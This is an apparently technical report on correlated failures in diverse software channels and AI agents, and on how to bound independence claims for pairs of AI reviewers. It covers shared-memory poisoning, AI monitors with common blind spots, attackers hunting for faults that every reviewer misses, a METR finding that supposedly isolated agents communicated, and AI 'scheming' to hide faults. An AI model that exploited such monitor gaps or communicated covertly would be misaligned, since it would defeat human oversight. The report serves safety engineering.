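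In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The apparently independent warning therefore depended on the same flawed judgement of the computers' health.

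An owner can make the two arguments more separate by basing the oracle on the plant's safety analysis instead of the software specification. The testers would then check whether the simulated fuel stayed cool enough, not just whether the program tripped at the specified temperature. The Task Force requires independent assessors to use different tools and techniques from the developers where practicable, and to justify any they share. Those differences reduce the risk of a common error, but they will not help if everyone has misunderstood the same accident.

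### What a regulator could accept

For the shutdown system, a regulator could accept failure-free tests of the complete pair as direct evidence for a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, if the owner can defend the simulator and the oracle. The Task Force recommends statistical testing where practicable. In principle, 460,000 failure-free tests could support 10⁻⁵, but small doubts about the tests matter more at that level, and the usual caution about claims below 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system would still be relevant.

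If the owner uses a belief about independence to justify running fewer tests, the regulator would do better to use the calculation to question the claim than to accept it as proof. If the owner cannot explain why the doubt is 10% rather than 30%, the resulting figure is not justified.

A proof can earn credit for the particular properties it establishes. The Task Force expects the owner to document the method's limits and show that it has been used successfully on something comparable. A proof of one program does not by itself provide a pfd for the pair, and proving some properties of two complex programs does not justify multiplying their pfds.

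The possibly-perfect argument could support a figure of around 10⁻⁵, but only if channel B is simple enough for engineers to examine completely, and the shutdown system's second program probably is not. If the owner replaced that program with a simple comparison of pressure against a fixed limit, the owner might then claim the 2 × 10⁻⁵ of Littlewood and Rushby's example. That is still twenty times worse than the 10⁻⁶ the owner wanted.

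## How far diverse AI agents fail together

AI agents from different companies fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and changing the company, the model or the programming language removes only part of the overlap. A coding agent is a language model with software (a harness) that lets it read files, run programs and correct its own work. Such agents have made it very cheap to produce a second or third version of a program. Engineers can also use AI systems as the channels themselves, for example by asking several models the same question and taking a vote.

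### Repeating the Knight–Leveson experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave coding agents the specification that Knight and Leveson's students had used in 1986. They ran 23 models in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each to write the program in Python, in Rust and in Pascal, giving 69 combinations. The agents also received 15 worked examples and a ready-made routine for comparing decimal numbers, but no suggested algorithm.

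As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. In twelve of the other cases the agent did not deliver the required program, in five the program crashed immediately, and in four it gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Twenty-seven never failed. Most of the others failed on a few hundred inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

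Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would give an expected 115.36 such inputs. The excess is about 29 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. The same test within each language gave an even clearer result.

| Programs | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
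| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The overall ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence. About 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve the worst program, which fails so often that some of its failures would coincide with others by chance. The count also treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 18 fail. Eighteen programs probably fail on most of these inputs, because the published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and 16 of those 18 fail on no others.

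Many programs from different companies failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of programs that came from different harnesses and had each failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs had identical sets of failures. The same was true of 81 of the 146 comparable pairs written in different languages.

### The shared mistake about circles

Most of the failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle containing them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly conclude that the points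 do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like ordinary bad geometry, on the kind of input that Eckhardt and Lee would call difficult. The description better suits another fault that Ron's team found. The specification did not define how to measure a certain angle, and two formulas that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers once the comparison routine allowed for rounding.

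The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

None of the eleven admitted Codex programs failed. A company that bought two of them would have done better than many companies that bought from two suppliers, despite having no diversity of harness or supplier.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups had no failures. The largest number of failures fell from 10,469 to 419. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice, and these averages support that conclusion.

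Independent failures would have made the groups far better still. If three independent programs each fail with a small probability p, at least two of them fail together with probability of about 3p². At the average failure rate, this gives

3 × (3.87 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

or less than one failure per million inputs, compared with the 131 observed. The comparison is rough because the programs differ so widely, but that could hardly account for a gap of nearly 300 times.

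The average also hides how much the benefit varied between groups. When only one of a group's three programs had the circle mistake, the other two outvoted it. In groups with two or three such programs, which the published counts imply were 31% of the total, the vote was wrong on all 419 inputs and did no better than one of those programs alone.

Much of the average gain came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for 56% of single-program failures. The counts imply that without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures and groups of three about 123, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. One bad program similarly affected the voting results from the 1986 data.

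By the same counts, an average pair in a one-out-of-two system would fail together on about 57 inputs per million. That is seven times better than an average single program, but nearly 400 times worse than the square of the average failure rate. Pairs of the students' programs were 50 times better than a single program and 26 times worse than the squared rate, so on this task adding a second program helped less with coding agents than with students.

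These factors come from one task. Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would repeat its mistake on a second attempt. Each model wrote up to three of the 48 programs, so they are not the work of 48 separate developers. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

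### A wider range of programming tasks

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, they checked whether each pair of programs failed the same tests more often than expected by chance, given how many tests each failed. The excess was statistically significant for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

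On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote of three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures had been independent, and what fraction of that gain voting achieved.

| What the three programs had in common | Fraction achieved if the same | Fraction achieved if different |
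|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore helped much more than rewording the prompt. But the best pair of models reached 97%, while the strongest model alone reached 98%. A buyer who could identify that model in advance would have gained nothing by adding others.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, yet most had the same underlying mistake. They used only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. In the students' programs, by contrast, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had found that different mistakes made programs fail together. Neither a list of faults nor a short list of failed tests reliably predicts how often two programs will fail on the same demand.

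The percentages depend on the choice of problems, since Nogueira and colleagues left out those that were too easy or too hard for most models. The test also used contest problems, whose short, precise specifications make shared failures less likely than in real projects, where ambiguities can mislead every model at once.

### Shared wrong answers

Researchers have far more data on how language models answer questions than on how the programs they write fail. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models, and the other, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covered 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

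When two models both answered a question incorrectly on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

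Comparing the models with a random baseline somewhat exaggerates how related they are. If one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest, two unrelated models will often choose it, as two unrelated people would. This matters less to a safety engineer than to someone studying why the models agree, because two models choosing the same wrong answer is a joint failure whatever the cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This worries them because companies increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker will miss mistakes that it also makes.

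Models whose mistakes are more similar can still fail together less often. Suppose that two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, and that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. They fail together on 20% of questions. If two stronger models each get 5% wrong, and the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, they fail together on only 3%. The stronger pair is much safer, even though its second model is right on only 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 50% for the weaker pair.

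Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that weaker models share simple mistakes that stronger ones avoid. The measures also differed, since Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed. It is too early to say whether better models will make diversity more or less useful.

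### Why agreement is not joint failure

Two models can agree because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they fail together. It is least informative when the models are accurate. If two models each get 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, they agree on 98% of the questions when they share no errors and on 100% when they share them all.

| Questions both get wrong | Overall agreement | Joint failure rate |
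|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 |
| 1 (independence) | 98.02% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 99.00% | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 100% | 10⁻² |

Agreement hardly changes between the first row and the third, but the joint failure rate rises from zero to half of each model's own failure rate. So 99% agreement alone is not evidence that both models are reliable, or that they are dangerously alike.

Goel and colleagues designed their measure, CAPA, to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

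CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. The calculation also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two options count as similar even if they choose differently. However, CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones and is not a joint failure rate.

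Correlation between failures is closer to what an engineer needs, but the same correlation can mean very different things at different levels of accuracy. If two models each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation φ, then

P(both fail) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each fail on 30% of questions (p = 0.3) and their failures have a correlation of φ = 0.05, they fail together on about 10% of questions, only slightly more than the 9% expected under independence. With the same φ and p = 10⁻³, the joint failure rate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 51 times the independent figure. A correlation that looks negligible on a hard benchmark would therefore invalidate an independence claim about two very reliable channels. When failures are rare and the channels are equally reliable, φ nearly equals the beta factor.

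Correlation can be low even when one channel fails on every input that the other fails on, if the first channel is much worse overall. In the coding-agent experiment, the counts imply that the worst program failed on all 419 inputs that the programs with the circle mistake failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for any of them. Its correlation with each was only about 0.2 because it also failed on some 10,000 other inputs.

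In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then used the answers of the other models in the study to correct for how tempting each wrong answer was, which removes the main weakness of the random baseline.

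Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and tried to predict which pairs would fail together from the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Differences in the meaning of those answers predicted almost nothing. A better predictor was how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers by compressing them together, after a correction for how often each character appeared. Corrected shared failure still averaged 0.086 among the pairs most different by this measure, about half the 0.167 among the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

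| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | The same answer, right or wrong | Whether the models agree because they are accurate |
| Agreement when both are wrong | The same wrong answer, among joint failures | How often both are wrong |
| CAPA | Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts | Whether the shared answers are right |
| Tieman and Markou's measure | The same wrong answer, when at least one model is wrong | Joint failures with two different wrong answers |

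The last omission matters for a one-out-of-two system, which fails when both channels are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways. In a voting system, it matters whether the wrong answers match, because two models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right.

### When every model is wrong

None of these pairwise measures can show how often three or more models all fail. For example, three models might each fail half the time. In one case, either none fails or exactly two do, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. In a second case, either exactly one fails or all three do, again with four equally likely outcomes. Any two models fail independently in both cases, but the three never all fail in the first case and all fail a quarter of the time in the second.

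Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often every model gets the same question wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63, or 7.9%. These counts are small, and the 95% interval for the programming figure is 2.6% to 17.6%.

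The form of the question had a large effect on how often the models failed together. When Chen gave models 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess right. Multiple-choice tests may therefore greatly underestimate joint failure among agents that have to produce their own answers.

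A system that picks one of its models' answers can't be right when every model is wrong, so the all-wrong rate limits its accuracy. Most methods of choosing fall well short of that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

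Diversity helps more when the models are similarly accurate. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. Chen treats this as supporting evidence from one setting, not an established rule.

Some researchers express the overlap as a number of "effective" votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives

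effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged answers. The nine are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for judges whose errors all have the same positive correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that the chance of a wrong majority vote does not shrink to zero as the number of models grows.

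The figure is meaningful only if it is calculated from errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation used the models' answers rather than their errors. By that method, five models that were always right would agree every time and count as one. Even when the figure is calculated from errors, it describes how much an average of votes varies, so an engineer cannot raise one model's failure probability to the power of 2.2 to get a joint failure rate.

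A small experiment can miss overlap between models' failures. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages and list the hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, the best model never failed, the second failed in 7 of 69 runs and the weakest in 30 of 70. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs.

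This looks better than independence, but all seven of the second model's failures came from one chemical, and the weakest model failed on three others. With only seven chemicals, two such models would fail on different chemicals by chance four times in seven. Running the same chemical ten times added very little information about joint failure. The majority vote failed once, when a lost connection left only two models voting, so the voting mechanism can fail too.

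### What the agents share

Two channels that run on the same model share nearly everything, and two models from the same company often share a great deal. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, probably because one was built from the other. Models from different suppliers can also fail together. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, with no publicly stated connection between them. In Chen's data, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families, so changing supplier removed only a small part of the correlation.

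Shared training data is a plausible reason for the rest, because most developers train on much of the same public text. The evidence is indirect, since companies rarely publish their training data and nobody in these studies trained otherwise identical models on different data to see whether their errors differed. Goel and colleagues found that a different internal architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ, which at least suggests that architecture is not the main cause.

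Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to Nogueira and colleagues' results, but all three styles contained the same description of the problem, so this does not show that a shared prompt is harmless. If that description had been wrong, every program would have inherited the error, just as two human teams inherit a mistake in their common specification.

Agents can also inherit mistakes from tools and from earlier agents. Tunctürk and colleagues gave all three models the same saved images of each web page. If the software that captured the pages had cut off a line, the models could not have recovered it by voting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents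 corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

Shared memory is a more recent and potentially very strong common cause of failure. Many systems let agents save what they learn for others to use. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents read from and write to a common store, then asked another agent questions that it had to answer from the store alone. If the store contained a false belief and nothing to contradict it, the agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time across four model families, from small open models to Claude Opus 5.

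If both channels of a system rely on the store, a false entry acts like a mistake in a shared specification, and using two different models gives little protection against it.

Copying makes such errors hard to detect. When one agent rewords a belief from the store and saves it again, the store seems to hold two independent sources. Li and colleagues tried requiring two separate sources, but this rule let in 12% to 31% of the false claims and only 5% to 13% of the true ones. Accepting only claims labelled as coming from an authoritative source worked much better, but it relies on the label being right, and a false claim with an authoritative label can pass.

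Agents can pass on habits and code as well as facts. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an agent rewarded for long answers saves records of its work, and a later agent that reads them starts to write long answers too, even though nobody rewards it for length. The effect did not appear in every system. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), groups of three agents shared a library of skills, which are reusable pieces of code. Between 62% and 65% of the skills an agent used came from a teammate, and these borrowed skills failed about as often as they did for the agents that wrote them. Sharing skills is efficient, but it also spreads any fault in a popular skill to every agent that uses it.

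Agents may also share information in ways their developers never intended. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

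## Writing an independence claim for diverse AI agents

No regulator has yet set a limit on the credit for using two diverse AI agents, so a company that wants credit has to adapt rules meant for ordinary software. It can honestly claim only an upper bound on how often the agents fail together, based on a test of both. That bound is valid only while the agents and their work stay the same.

### What regulators say about AI and diversity

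The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software applies its binding positions and recommended practices to AI, so two AI channels in a reactor's safety system would face the same demands as two conventional programs. The Task Force updated seven chapters for its 2026 revision, but not those on diversity and reliability. An applicant has to work out what the positions mean for, for example, two models with the same training data. ONR also applies the same regulatory principles to AI as to any other technology.

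The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither requirements nor guidance. They expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful for AI, and warn that one AI system installed at several reactors could fail at all of them from a common cause. They also write that there is currently no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. If so, an engineer has no pfds to multiply for two AI channels, even if the channels fail independently.

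Research for ONR has not filled this gap. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, lists diversity and combinations of several models as subjects for future research, and places the nuclear industry early in the first of three phases. In aviation, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains how the agency intends to develop assurance methods, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* gives the terms of reference for a rulemaking task. All three describe future work, and none specifies how much credit an applicant could claim for adding a second model.

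AI safety researchers have begun to write safety cases of their own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example for a company called RobotCorp. Its main claim is that RobotCorp's coding agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The example argues only that RobotCorp could make a case for deploying the agent safely after adding certain controls and producing the evidence. It covers one agent and gives no rule for two. Its format could still be useful for a pair because it sets out "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and every shared cause of failure is a possible defeater.

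Other researchers have identified the problem without proposing a limit. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI risk is much higher if different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern about agents that share a base model or tools, but notes that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

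The steps below for diverse agents therefore had to be inferred from older practice with software, and no regulator has endorsed them.

### Define the hazard and the demands

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, and uses two AI agents to review every change to the pumps' software. The agents run on models from different developers. If either agent objects to a change, an engineer examines it before release. The hazard is that both agents miss a fault that could make a pump deliver a dangerous dose.

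A demand here is a change that contains such a fault. Harmless changes don't count, because they contain no fault for an agent to miss. If one change in 50 contains a dangerous fault, dividing the number of faults both agents miss by the total number of changes would make the pair's failure rate look 50 times lower than it is.

Before it sees any results, the company also has to decide what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges that could allow or block another agent's proposed action, or answer "review" to pass the decision to a person. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss. For the pumps, "review" should count as a catch only if an engineer actually examines the change, and the company needs separate evidence of how often engineers then find the fault.

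### Test each agent alone

The company next measures each agent's miss rate, using the model version, instructions and tools the agent will have in service. It cannot take this rate from the agent's stated confidence in its answers. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) warns that confidence scores are at best approximations, and that engineers should not treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations.

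An agent's low miss rate does not show how much it adds to a system that already has another agent. One of Yang's safeguards was a fixed-rule filter. Adding more rules cut the filter's own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the harmful actions that had got past any group of three AI judges.

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each agent objects to 5% of sound changes, the pair will object to between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their objections overlap. Dependence helps here, because two agents that raise the same false alarms waste less of the engineers' time.

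### List everything the agents share

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests assessing a group of AI reviewers that votes on an action by counting the fewest underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to get the action approved. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same out-of-date monitoring data, the count is one. Adding reviewers cannot raise the count unless the company also requires more approvals.

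The number of faults needed for a joint failure can fall as engineers investigate. Two reviewers that fetch data through separate interfaces may appear to need two faults to fail together, until someone discovers that both interfaces read from the same database.

For the pump reviewers, the list might look like this:

| Shared element | How it could cause joint misses | What the company should record |
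|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | One developer built its model from the other's, or both started from a third | What each developer discloses about the model's origins |
| Training data | Both models learned the same mistake about dosing | What is known, with overlap assumed where nothing is |
| Instructions | The prompt tells both agents to skip a file that matters | The full text each agent receives |
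| Documents | An out-of-date dosing table misleads both agents | Where each document originally came from |
| Tools | A test program reports success after a crash | The name and version of each tool |
| Memory | One agent saves a false conclusion and the other reads it | Which agents can read and write each store |
| Evaluator | Whoever marks the test overlooks the same faults | How the evaluator knows the right answer |
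| Update route | One update changes both agents on the same day | Who can make changes and who approves them |

A shared evaluator can hide joint failures, although it does not cause them. For example, the company might ask a third AI model to invent the faults for its test. If that model resembles the two reviewers, it may leave out the faults that all three overlook, which would make the joint miss rate look too low.

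The company can use the list to decide where to look for joint failures and which changes to watch for later. The list does not include a failure rate, so the company still has to measure one.

### Measure how often they fail together

To measure joint failures, the company has to give both agents the same faults and record which agents miss each one. It cannot calculate the overlap from the agents' separate miss rates.

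Agents from different suppliers still need this test. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using two different models reduced this dependence, but choosing them from different companies made no significant further difference.

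Bhardwaj and colleagues also considered ways to avoid measuring the overlap in full. Engineers can assume the worst possible overlap, which is safe but often useless. For example, if four agents must all succeed and they average less than 75%, the guaranteed success rate is zero. Engineers can also fit a standard statistical model of dependence, but if the model has the wrong form, collecting more data will make the answer more precise without correcting the error.

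Their own method finds the worst result consistent with the joint outcomes they measured, and assumes nothing else about dependence. In one four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the success rate they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%. The pump company has only two agents, so it can simply count the faults that both miss.

Past incidents and faults found in earlier reviews are a good starting point for a representative test. If the company tries several pairs of agents, it should choose a pair using one set of faults and measure the joint rate on another, because the best result among several pairs is partly due to luck.

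### Claim an upper bound

Suppose the company inserts 20,000 faults into its software for the test. Agent A misses 200 of them, or 1%, and so does agent B. If they failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2

but the test finds 60. Agent B has missed 30% of the faults that got past agent A, although it misses only 1% of all faults.

The observed joint miss rate is 60 in 20,000, or 0.3%. Another sample of faults might have given a somewhat higher figure, so the company should claim a one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the highest rate at which a test would still have a 5% chance of finding 60 joint misses or fewer. It is about 74 in 20,000, or 0.37%. The improvement over a single agent that the company can support is therefore

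1% / 0.37% ≈ 2.7

whereas multiplying the two miss rates would suggest an improvement of 100 times.

Using only the 200 faults that agent A missed gives a similar answer. B also missed 60 of these, so the 95% upper bound on B's miss rate on such faults is about 36%, for a gain of about 2.8.

The table shows what the company could claim if the same test had found a different number of joint misses.

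| Joint misses in 20,000 faults | 95% upper bound on the joint rate | Supportable gain over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% | 67-fold |
| 2 (independence) | 0.031% | 32-fold |
| 20 | 0.15% | 7-fold |
| 60 | 0.37% | 2.7-fold |
| 200 | 1.1% | None |

Even a test with no joint misses would not support a hundredfold gain, because the company would need to test about 30,000 faults without a joint miss to claim a joint rate of 0.01%.

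These bounds count every fault as separate evidence. Suppose the company wrote only 2,000 distinct faults and made ten slightly different versions of each, and each agent either catches all ten versions of a fault or misses all ten. The 60 joint misses are then six separate events in 2,000. The upper bound rises to 0.59% and the gain falls to 1.7.

### Work out what happens if both agents fail

The company should also calculate the consequences of being wrong about the overlap. Suppose that 500 dangerous faults reach the reviewers each year.

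| Assumption | Faults that get past both agents each year |
|---|---|
| Independence | 0.05 |
| The measured upper bound | 1.9 |
| Complete dependence, with B missing everything that A misses | 5 |
| Neither agent catches anything | 500 |

The result can be worse than complete dependence, which assumes that each agent still misses only 1% of faults. A false note in shared memory, such as one that engineers have already checked a module, could make both agents miss every fault in it. The company therefore needs to know what would protect patients if both reviewers failed, which is essentially what the NRC asks about a reactor's digital channels.

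If five missed faults a year would be unacceptable, a safety case that relies on 1.9 has very little margin. The company would do better to add other protection than to refine its estimate of the overlap.

### When the claim stops being valid

A joint test applies only to the agents that took it. Adelard writes that any change to a model's training data, algorithm or training process can alter its behaviour in unpredictable ways, and may introduce errors that appear unrelated to the change. The company should therefore withdraw its claim when any of these things happens:

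- A developer updates or replaces either model.
- Someone changes an agent's instructions, tools or source documents.
- One agent writes to memory that the other can read.
- The agents begin to review a different kind of software, such as code for a new pump.
- Someone discovers a shared element that the test could not have revealed as a cause of failure.
- The agents miss more faults together in service than the bound allows.

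Some of these changes are easy to overlook. Yang requested one version of a model and received another in 50 of 112 batches of questions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. A company that does not save this information may not know which agents it has tested or is using.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a summary of discussions with nuclear companies about two uses of AI, recommends assessing the impact of a change and repeating only as much validation as that impact justifies. A new layout for the agents' reports might need only a brief check. But when a developer updates a model, the customer rarely knows exactly what has changed, so repeating the whole joint test is much safer. Repeating it takes fairly little work because the faults already exist, but the company should keep some of them secret in case the rest end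 up in a model's training data.

If the agents save notes to a shared memory every few minutes, an independence claim that lapses with each new note is useless. The company could instead give each agent its own memory, or freeze the shared memory and test each new version before the agents use it.

RobotCorp's claim is more ambitious because it covers any updates over the next three months. Tests of today's agent cannot support that part of the claim. RobotCorp would also need evidence about how it will check each update before the new version can do harm.

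The company should decide in advance what to do when its claim lapses. If agent B's model has changed, the company may be able to rely on agent A's separate miss rate until it repeats the joint test. If both models have changed, the company has no valid rate for either, and engineers may have to review every change themselves.

### A dishonest claim and an honest one

The company could describe its results like this:

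> Two independent AI reviewers, from different developers, each catch 99% of dangerous faults. Together they catch 99.99%.

The agents come from different developers, and each caught 99% of the faults in the test. But calling them "independent" implies that their 1% miss rates can be multiplied, giving a joint miss rate of 0.01%. In the company's own results, the pair caught 99.7% of the faults and missed 0.3%, 30 times as many as the claim implies.

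An honest version is longer:

> We tested reviewers A and B on 20,000 faults based on our past incidents. Each missed 200, including 60 that both missed. We claim with 95% confidence that the pair would miss no more than 0.37% of faults drawn from the same population. This limit is about 2.7 times lower than the 1% that each reviewer missed alone. We do not claim that the reviewers fail independently. The claim excludes deliberate attacks and new kinds of fault. It applies to the model versions, instructions, tools and memory listed in the test record, and lapses if any of them changes.

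An assessor can check every sentence of this version. The company should attach the list of shared elements and the results for each fault, so that the assessor can see whether the 60 joint misses have something in common. If 50 of them involve unit conversion, the company has found a weakness it can fix, and an engineer should review changes of that kind until it does.

### Attackers and unfamiliar faults

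A random sample shows how often the agents fail on faults like those sampled, but an attacker will look for a fault that both agents miss, however rare. If the joint miss rate is 0.3%, a thousand random attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one that gets past both agents. An attacker with access to the same models can make these attempts in private and submit only one that works. A skilled attacker who learns from each failure would probably need far fewer attempts.

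The same problem could arise if an AI agent writes the software and deliberately hides a fault. Researchers use the term "scheming" for an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims, and the RobotCorp safety case examines this possibility in more detail than any other. Yang's tests included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that the results do not show protection against attacks aimed at misses the safeguards share.

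Unfamiliar faults can cause problems even without an attacker. Yang's rule-based filter missed about 13% of harmful actions overall, but 53% of those in a set covering areas its rules were not designed for. Adelard considers it very difficult to estimate how often an AI system will fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Even a small share of unfamiliar faults could overwhelm the measured rate. If 2% of future faults were of a new kind that both agents always missed, and the agents missed 0.3% of the rest together, the joint miss rate would be

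0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.003 ≈ 2.3%

which is more than twice the rate at which a single agent missed faults in the test.

The company should still invite experts to attack the reviewers and test them on unusual faults. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they do not produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how often attackers will appear or what new faults will arise. For attacks and unusual faults, the safety case should assume that both agents fail and show what else protects the patient.

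### When a simple check earns more credit

It may be better to pair an AI agent with a simple check that does not use AI than with a second AI agent. Yang compared the two arrangements on 560 harmful actions. A rule-based filter and an AI judge missed seven of the same actions, close to the eight expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges with similar miss rates missed 29 of the same actions, when about six would be expected. The filter matches patterns in the text without a language model, so it shares no training data with the judge.

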